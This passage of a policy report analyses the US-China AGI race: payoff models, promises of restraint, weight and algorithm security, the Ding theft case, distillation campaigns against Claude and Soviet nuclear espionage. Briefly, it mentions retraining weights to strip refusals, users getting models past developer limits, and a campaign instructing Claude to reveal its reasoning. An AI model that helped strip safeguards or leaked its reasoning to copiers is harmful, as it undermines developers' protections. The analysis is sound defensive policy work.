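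Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side of the inequality is then 16. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, compared with 60 if both keep to the baseline. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 34 by keeping to the baseline and 50 by accelerating too. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each. If c is 25, a country that accelerates alone gets only 51, so neither wants to break an agreement to keep to the baseline.

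Katzke and Futerman believe the real situation is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In RAND's terms, they argue that A and c rise together, because racing to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the world would also be extremely dangerous. Abraham and colleagues treat A and c as independent, but note that a link between them could change what the countries choose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler payoff table. A country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 1 if both race (lowered from 2 to account for the risks) and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so their case depends on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. They could also reasonably have lowered the payoff for racing alone to less than 3, since a country that races alone can lose control of its AI too.

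In the RAND model, sharing the benefits of AGI could also make going slowly a stable choice. In the example where c is 10, suppose the winner promises to hand over benefits worth 20, so that A falls to 80 and B rises to 40. The left side of the inequality then drops from 16 to 8, which is enough to make going slowly stable. But the winner would have to keep this promise after it had won. Benefits that arrive earlier are more convincing, although sharing the technology itself would shorten the lead.

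In reality, countries can change their pace as they go. In a repeated version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be a country's return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If the countries fix their pace until AGI arrives, neither wants to leave the baseline when

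((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example with c at 10, the second bracket equals 6. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, a country has to earn only about 0.7 points more per round by going slowly than by accelerating alone, but if the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 points more. Cooperation is therefore easier to start while AGI still looks distant. Even then it may be difficult, because a country would often expect to earn more from ordinary AI by accelerating alone than by going slowly.

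Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. But a race could start even if only one of them thought the risks were small. If Beijing expected Washington to accelerate for that reason, Beijing's best response would be to accelerate too, however dangerous it thought the race was. An agreement to go slowly also requires each side to check what the other is doing.

### What a restrained leader would have to prove

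In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it might gain overwhelming power through AI despite these dangers. They call threatening adversaries' survival "trampling", and define restraint as deciding not to do this even if AI made it easy. The United States could still build the strongest AI and profit from it.

A rival's doubts would come from the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. One, the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold when the leader is much stronger than it is today. A trillion-dollar fine might deter Washington now, but not if AI had made the US economy many times larger. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a government would act once other countries could no longer resist it.

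The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c / V

Here p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is the rival's loss from war and V is its loss if the leader does turn aggressive. If V is ten times c, the rival waits rather than going to war only if it puts p at 10% or less. A government that faces a presidential election every four years would find it hard to promise that the chance will stay that low.

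### Why wasting money proves nothing

A leader can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of such costs.

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture of goodwill |
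| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a programme that shows goodwill |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a neutral party |

Sunk costs often work as signals because a bluffer is unwilling to accept them. For example, a student who studies for three years to earn a certificate shows some commitment to the profession. But an aggressive leader would give up more to make a gesture of restraint than an honest leader would, because it expects to gain more from the resulting delay.

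Suppose the leader would lose 50 points in a preventive war started by a rival, and a convincing gesture would avert that war. An honest leader would sacrifice up to 50 points to make the gesture. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 150, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 100 by dominating its rivals. The aggressive leader would therefore accept any sacrifice that the honest one would, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. Instalment costs, which are spread over time, also fail, because the leader bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

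Tying hands can work, but only if the leader would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain from dominance. The rival then no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces, since neither kind would break the promise. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough loss. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, which would hardly matter to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, because a leader that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant, but they don't expect this to be enough on its own.

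### Putting a deposit at risk

The United States could back a promise not to dominate a rival by placing valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party and agreeing to lose them if it broke the promise. This deposit relies on material loss instead of reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds as long as the gain from dominance does not exceed the deposit.

Suppose Washington deposits $3 trillion, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise to forgo dominance. If dominance were worth $2 trillion to it, breaking the promise would leave it $1 trillion worse off than keeping it. If AI later raised the value of dominance to $10 trillion, breaking the promise would leave it $7 trillion better off. The deposit would have to grow with the American economy to keep the promise believable.

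A powerful leader might also take its deposit back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, its expected loss from breaking the promise would be only $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion gain. The deposit would have to be at least $4 trillion for the expected loss to match the gain. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the holder at once.

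The date of return creates another difficulty, because if Washington could collect the money in 2035, an aggressive government would wait until 2036. Patell and Guest propose depositing AI chips instead, which the United States could keep abroad indefinitely and operate remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy them. This would go against Aschenbrenner's advice to build the clusters at home and would probably expose American models to more spying. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

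### Making dominance impossible

A leader could go further and remove its own ability to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI without the abilities that threaten other states, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or its AI might have those abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another state's survival, even if its owner ordered it to.

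Washington could start by writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. This would send a modest signal even if officials could easily bypass it. A full guarantee would be far harder, because users can still get models to do things developers have tried to prevent. An AI that refused to design weapons might also make scientific discoveries that led to them, and a model that kept to its limits might help build a successor without any. Developers could try to make each generation pass the limits on to the next, but Patell and Guest warn that this could also lock in the developers' mistakes.

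A rival would have to be able to check any American guarantee of restraint. Inspectors would need to show that the American systems they knew about could not or would not help dominate other countries, and that the United States had no other powerful systems, which might mean tracking most of its large computing sites. They would have to repeat their inspections, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests for such help. Closer inspections might also reveal more American methods to the countries most eager to copy them.

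Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verifying compliance with a ban. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, conditions under which inspection has worked before. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's view that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. It also doesn't fit the present industry, in which the companies closest to AGI sell their models to the public. The argument would be more plausible if governments moved the most advanced work to separate sites.

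Some of Patell and Guest's proposals concern weapons, such as active shields, which can fire only after an enemy attacks. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and neither side could make them misidentify who had attacked first. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location.

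Automatic degradation would punish the United States for attacking first, perhaps by cutting the power to crucial military data centres when sensors detected an American strike. Patell and Guest find a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a serious complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But an enemy that faked evidence of an American strike could disable American forces just before attacking them. Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and do not claim that it should.

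### What Washington could do now

Less drastic measures would make it harder for one president to use AI against another country without anyone objecting. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

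Congress could also close gaps in the covert-action rules that let a president withhold information from most members of the intelligence committees. The Pentagon could pledge to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, and give more members of Congress access to the weapons programmes. Such reforms could reassure a rival, but they could also alarm it. Beijing, for example, might take sudden new rules on AI superweapons as a sign that the United States was about to acquire them.

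Each of these measures is weak alone, and Patell and Guest propose combining several. A president could still ignore Congress, but would then have to overcome legal objections, officials with a record of restraint and perhaps an AI that refused to help. Foreign governments might see some of this resistance, but much less in secret programmes.

### Why doubt makes a promise easier to believe

Patell and Guest don't think these measures would fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would become dominant and would want to trample them. But real governments are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would want to use it against them.

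In the earlier example, a rival that thought being trampled was ten times as bad as war would tolerate only a 10% chance of American aggression. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that an AI-based decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States would obtain one. It then sees a 25% chance that the United States will gain the power to trample it, and would wait as long as the chance of the United States using that power was 40% or less. Promises that lowered its estimate of that chance from 60% to 35% would make waiting the better choice, but they would not be enough for a rival that was certain of American dominance.

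Rivals may also expect an American advantage to be temporary. A promise would then need to last only until they caught up or found another source of security, and they would worry less about who might be president in twenty years.

Fearon's work on nuclear deterrence could therefore help to reassure Beijing, while boasts about decisive superiority do the opposite. But if Chinese intelligence learned that American AI was rapidly improving itself, Beijing might quickly become much more confident that dominance was possible and that the United States was about to achieve it. The arithmetic would then move back towards the 10% limit when Washington most needed Beijing to believe it. New institutions and inspections take years to set up, so a leader would have to begin while its rivals still doubted that it could achieve dominance.

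### Whether restraint gives away the advantage

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. People who want to hold the lead may object that restraint concedes too much to an adversary, but in Patell and Guest's view, Washington would give up only the ability to destroy other states, which is worth less than avoiding such a war. The United States made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

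This answers the charge of generosity, but the leader might still have to concede a lot. Once it had convincingly ruled out overwhelming force, it would have to offer other countries more in return for the non-proliferation and safety rules that Aschenbrenner wanted. Rivals might also learn that threats of war produce concessions, and demand promises about Taiwan or trade next. Patell and Guest recognise that rivals might make unreasonable demands, and suggest that researchers focus on how to make reasonable promises, such as a promise to respect sovereignty.

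The objection is stronger against the drastic measures. Washington would give up little by consulting Congress if it had no plans to attack anyone, but a kill switch for military data centres could make it lose a war that another state started. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely a preventive attack is. If leaders rarely start one against a nuclear power, less risky forms of reassurance may be enough.

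### Promises in both directions

Patell and Guest mainly consider what the United States could do alone, whereas Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would have to give up its last means of stopping the other, so a state that had fallen behind would need something in exchange, most obviously the leader's promise not to threaten its survival. The two promises support each other, since a leader that doesn't expect an attack has less reason to hide its work.

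In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe raise another possibility, an "AI cartel" in which the leading powers would cooperate to keep control of the technology. They might do so without trusting each other, because each would lose if terrorists or unstable governments obtained dangerous AI. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. But a cartel would not stop one member from dominating another, and countries outside it would have good reason to develop their own AI.

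American and Chinese diplomats have made a modest start. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

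An incident channel could help if an AI system escaped control or if one side mistook an accident for an attack. Neither the channel nor the dialogue by itself limits what a country may build or lets anyone inspect it. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as weak evidence, since a government can give them regardless of its intentions. But they think regular meetings can help when intentions might change, because each new government has to renew the assurances or visibly fail to. Diplomats can also find out whether the other side believes a promise while there is still time to offer a stronger one.

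## Whether the technology can be kept from theft and copying

A leading state can offer its rivals promises, deposits or a share of the benefits only while it still has something they lack. Rivals could close that gap without military force by stealing a model's weights, learning the unpublished methods behind it, or training their own models on the answers it gives to customers. Each route gives a rival something different, and a measure that blocks one may not block the others.

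### What a stolen model would be worth

A model's weights are the product of all the chips, data and research that went into training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Engineers might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief could then retrain the model to drop its safeguards, or search it for weaknesses that the leader's own systems share.

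The number of chips a rival has limits what it can do with a stolen model. Serving a few analysts would take little compute, but running millions of artificial workers would take a great deal. If the leader had 16 times as much compute as the rival, the ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for the United States and China, it could run 16 copies for every one the rival ran.

A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. No foreign state is known to have been behind either leak, and within months developers were releasing better models for free.

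An AI that could do AI research might keep its value for much longer. Whoever stole it could use it to develop a successor, as Aschenbrenner feared, and their progress would then depend mostly on compute. Theft of the weights is therefore a temporary setback for the leader if the model is only a product, but it could be a lasting one if the model can improve itself.

The leader might not know about the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. Suppose a government believes it is nine months ahead and slows down for six months to work on safety. If a rival already has the weights, the government no longer has the lead it is relying on. Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, so to follow it they need to know whether anyone has stolen their weights.

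### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report also introduced a scale of five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Much of the debate now uses this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it and extends it from model weights to methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
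|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

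The strongest states can mount operations of the fourth kind more than 100 times a year. They reserve the fifth kind for a handful of targets, but a government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power would surely make it one of them. A leader therefore needs level 5 security to protect its weights from such a rival. RAND offers little assurance that even level 5 would be enough. It says a system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, but only that one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

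At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would keep the most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the outside world, inside hardened buildings that block stray electronic signals. Staff would need government clearance or an equivalent. They could not work from home, would face limits on travel and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and each compartment would buy its equipment through a separate supply chain, in case a foreign state had tampered with one of the chains. The rules would apply even if they stopped important work. Such buildings can take years to construct and approve, so a state that waited until AGI was close would probably finish them too late.

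The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in May 2026, is an attempt to turn level 5 into a working standard. It is based on the view that AI data centres need their own rules, which protect researchers' productivity and which engineers can update as the technology changes.

### Where the companies stand

Individual companies are hard to place on this scale. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on the dangers of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various security standards, not only RAND's. The companies also differed on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

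Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its security. When it tightened security for its strongest model in May 2025, it did not claim to be able to stop a state that specifically targeted it, so its claims did not cover much of what RAND's top two security levels require. Eighteen months later, it was delaying a new model, partly to protect the weights better.

A company has good commercial reasons to guard its models, but these reasons may not be strong enough. If a foreign state copies the weights, the company loses some business, while the country may lose its lead. The company also bears the whole cost of security, and a competitor that spends less may overtake it. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading laboratories who said the laboratories were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down.

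They looked at seven American security regimes, for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out four ways to govern AI security:

- **Binding standards.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet them, with inspections, government test attacks and penalties.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers would have to meet the standards only if they wanted to sell to the government.
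- **Industry certification.** Companies would write the rules together and expel those that broke them.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would share intelligence and help to vet staff, but compel nobody.

Only binding standards would cover every high-risk developer, and Mitch and colleagues think they offer the best chance of defending against states. They would also cost the industry the most. Small firms might be unable to afford them, and foreign competitors without such rules might gain ground. A state whose main concern is its lead has a particular reason to accept these drawbacks, because rivals could steal from one poorly guarded developer at the frontier the same technology that the others had spent money to protect.

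### Making theft slow

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 took up terabytes and expected them to grow. If the machines holding a 2-terabyte model could send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days. At 1 gigabyte a second, it would take 33 minutes.

The delay helps only if somebody is watching for unusual traffic, and the limit has to apply to all connections together. Ten connections, each with the same limit, would cut the time to just over two days. A thief might also settle for a cruder copy that stores each number less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the size would take about six days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a storage device.

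Serving customers requires letting some data leave the building, but text takes up very little space. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 English words, so a strict limit on outgoing data can still leave room for many answers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting algorithmic secrets. A 5,000-word description of a new training method takes up about 30 kilobytes and would pass through the same connection in three hundredths of a second. Someone could also memorize the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

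Unpublished methods for building models can be worth more to a rival than any single model, because it can use them in every model it builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained two years' worth of unpublished improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute. It would still be behind a leader that used the same methods on many more chips, but the improvements would make up for a good part of its chip shortage.

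Someone who steals a method still needs data, chips and engineers skilled enough to make it work on their own systems, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. A group without these resources could sell the method to someone who has them. China has large AI companies with experienced staff, so it is well placed to use any methods it learns.

Some methods lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently or invent something better, while others may stay valuable for years. Some become apparent as soon as the product is on sale. For example, once developers had seen models that reason through a problem in text before answering, they could start working out how to build their own. The secrets most worth guarding are those that rivals can't infer from the product and are unlikely to discover soon, such as an unusual way of preparing training data.

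Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a company's methods. Most of the extra ones involve watching, listening or talking, such as drawing out an employee in conversation or hiring someone who has just left. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about spying through people, but also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The companies' own AI assistants are a newer danger, because they may search the whole code base and show one team's secrets to another.

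Discussions among staff can expose a company's technology to theft. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology and took details from those discussions, The New York Times reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models, so even strong protection of the weights would not have prevented the loss.

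The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments and monitoring of employees' behaviour. At level 4, operating systems stop even privileged users in one compartment from reading another's files. A foreign agent who got a job at the company could then steal only part of its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, which would make its current model hard to steal but leave its methods easy to learn.

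### The case of Linwei Ding

A Google employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China, without hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent resident of the United States, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers it uses to train its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. They eventually counted more than 1,000 files and presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

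Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and networking equipment, and details of the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company and founding another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files could have saved Zhisuan years of design, but to replicate the platform it would still have needed factories to make the chips, and a great deal of money.

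In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported that an FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

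On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day for the remaining counts. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

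The case shows that the courts offer a leading state little protection for its secrets. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload, and no verdict could take back what he had learned. He also seems to have acted largely as an entrepreneur. A rival state can benefit from such people without recruiting them, so its opponents may have no order from Beijing to intercept or prove in court. But it is hard to judge from one case how common such thefts are, because the most successful thieves are never caught.

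### Copying through ordinary access

A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals learn from it through distillation, which means training their own models on its model's answers. Those answers are most useful when they include the model's reasoning, because a rival can then train its own model on the steps that led to a result as well as the result itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns and named seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for four of them.

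| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's campaign was crude but large, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account. Every request carried the same instruction to reveal Claude's reasoning, which helped Anthropic link the accounts, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

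Moonshot and DeepSeek were harder to spot. Anthropic says they secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges as training data. Such traffic would look much like ordinary use, because real people had written the questions. But the method also exposed those people by sending sensitive Chinese data to an American company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported that one question came from a user whom Anthropic believed to be linked to the Chinese army, and concerned a person tracked across hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu.

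These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on China. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, five of which also appear on Anthropic's list. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, but Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so the two lists may rest partly on the same evidence.

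In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that American companies want to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's list three months later. Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic accepts that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. For a state worried about its lead, the legal question matters less than how much ability the copier gains.

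Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not show this. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since a million easy questions may teach a model less than a thousand hard ones. The Chinese companies presumably found the data useful, since they went to such trouble to get it.

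A rival that copies a model by distillation still needs its own capable model to train, as well as chips and engineers. It learns only what the answers to its questions reveal, and it must question the original again when the original improves. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three successive versions of its Qwen models. Distillation alone therefore keeps a rival close behind the leader but does not put it ahead.

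That could change if the leader sold access to an AI that does research. Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using Claude to build training systems and to study new model designs. This is ordinary use of a capable assistant, and it speeds up the rival's research even if the rival never trains on the answers. A state that sold access to its AGI would let competitors use it as an automated researcher.

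Better defences can delay copying. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too well protected and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If that is typical, a company could keep copiers a generation behind by guarding its newest model most closely. It could also hide the model's reasoning, check customers' identities, or delay public release.

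Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is less hopeful. Stolen answers are sold as well as false accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of Claude's answers from data dealers, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models. Accusing a company in public may not stop it. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, but the figures it gave in September for Alibaba's alleged copying run to July. The only complete defence is to keep the model off the market, which would also cut off the revenue that pays for the next one.

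### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets is the obvious precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team and in 1945 gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Another physicist there, Theodore Hall, independently also gave the Soviets secrets. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American design.

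In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spying had brought the Soviet atomic bomb programme forward by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The American monopoly lasted about four years, so on Holloway's estimate spying shortened it from five or six years, a cut of between a fifth and a third.

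Spies could not supply the Soviet Union with uranium, which it was short of in 1945. Holloway reports that about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide that Soviet teams found in Germany may have saved another year. The country also had first-rate physicists, who checked the stolen information and were working on a better design of their own. A rival that stole AI methods would be in a similar position, but would need chips instead of uranium.

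A rival could use stolen model weights much sooner than the Soviet Union could use stolen bomb designs. Fuchs gave Moscow instructions for a bomb, and Soviet industry then spent four years making the plutonium and building one. A thief who copies a model has the finished product the same day and needs only chips to run it. Leads are also shorter in AI. Saving 18 months reduced the American nuclear lead without ending it, but the same saving would erase a lead of six to nine months.

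The Manhattan Project's leaders had to choose between secrecy and speed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow open discussion among the scientists there because they needed one another's ideas. This probably helped them finish sooner, but it also let the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs see more of the project. Fuchs had passed Britain's security checks, and the Americans had relied on them, so his case is an awkward precedent for those who want to include allies in a national AI project.

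### What secrecy costs

Strict compartments would hurt AI research because ideas from one part of the work often solve problems in another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether strong security was worth its drawbacks, but neither side disputed that it was needed or that the drawbacks were serious.

Tight security helps a leader only if it delays rivals more than it delays the leader's own research. As a rough example, suppose it slows that research by 20%, a loss of 2.4 months of progress over a year. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that China has gained about seven months by following American work closely, but rules inside the laboratories would remove only part of this gain, because much of it comes from published research and products on sale. If the rules removed a third of it, China would lose about as much time as the leader. Protecting model weights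 seems more worthwhile, because it mostly restricts access to a few machines and leaves researchers free to talk.

Secrecy could also drive away the people the lead depends on. Many top AI researchers come from China and could not easily get an American security clearance. Suspicion can push researchers out even without a formal ban. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage, and 61% said they had thought about leaving. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen had helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before American officials revoked his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of being a communist. Five years later they let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

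Ding's case shows that insiders pose a real risk, but nationality is a poor guide to which ones do. Fuchs had become a British subject, and Hall was born in New York. Limiting each employee's access and flagging unusual copying would guard against people like all three without excluding the many honest foreign researchers.

Closed projects also escape outside criticism. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, but every evaluator is one more person who could leak. A security officer might reasonably keep them out, and the public would then have to trust the developer's account of whether its system was safe. Staff who saw something dangerous might also find it harder to report, because the evidence would be secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers as early as level 2. In a national project, the authorities would have to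 provide someone with a security clearance, outside the chain of command, to hear employees' concerns.

Secrecy can itself reveal that a secret project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and moved to guarded sites, Beijing could draw a similar conclusion, and it would have little information to test its worst fears against.

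A leader can limit this alarm by disclosing its system's abilities while keeping the weights and training methods under heavy guard. Rivals can learn roughly what the system can do, how much compute it uses, and whether it is doing AI research without seeing either. The leader could let outsiders test the system under supervision and publish the results. Some methods might leak in the process, and a suspicious rival would wonder what the leader had left out. But this policy would give up much less security than opening the laboratory, and would leave rivals less to guess about than complete silence would.

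## How fast rivals would catch up

Rivals can also catch up through their own research, and in recent years they have never been far behind. How much a leading state could do with AGI before a rival also had it depends on how many months the rival would need and how quickly the leader could use it.

### Measures of the gap in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so that comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

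The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics, programming and hacking (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. The newest figure, from October, also concerns cyber skills and appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

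| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months |
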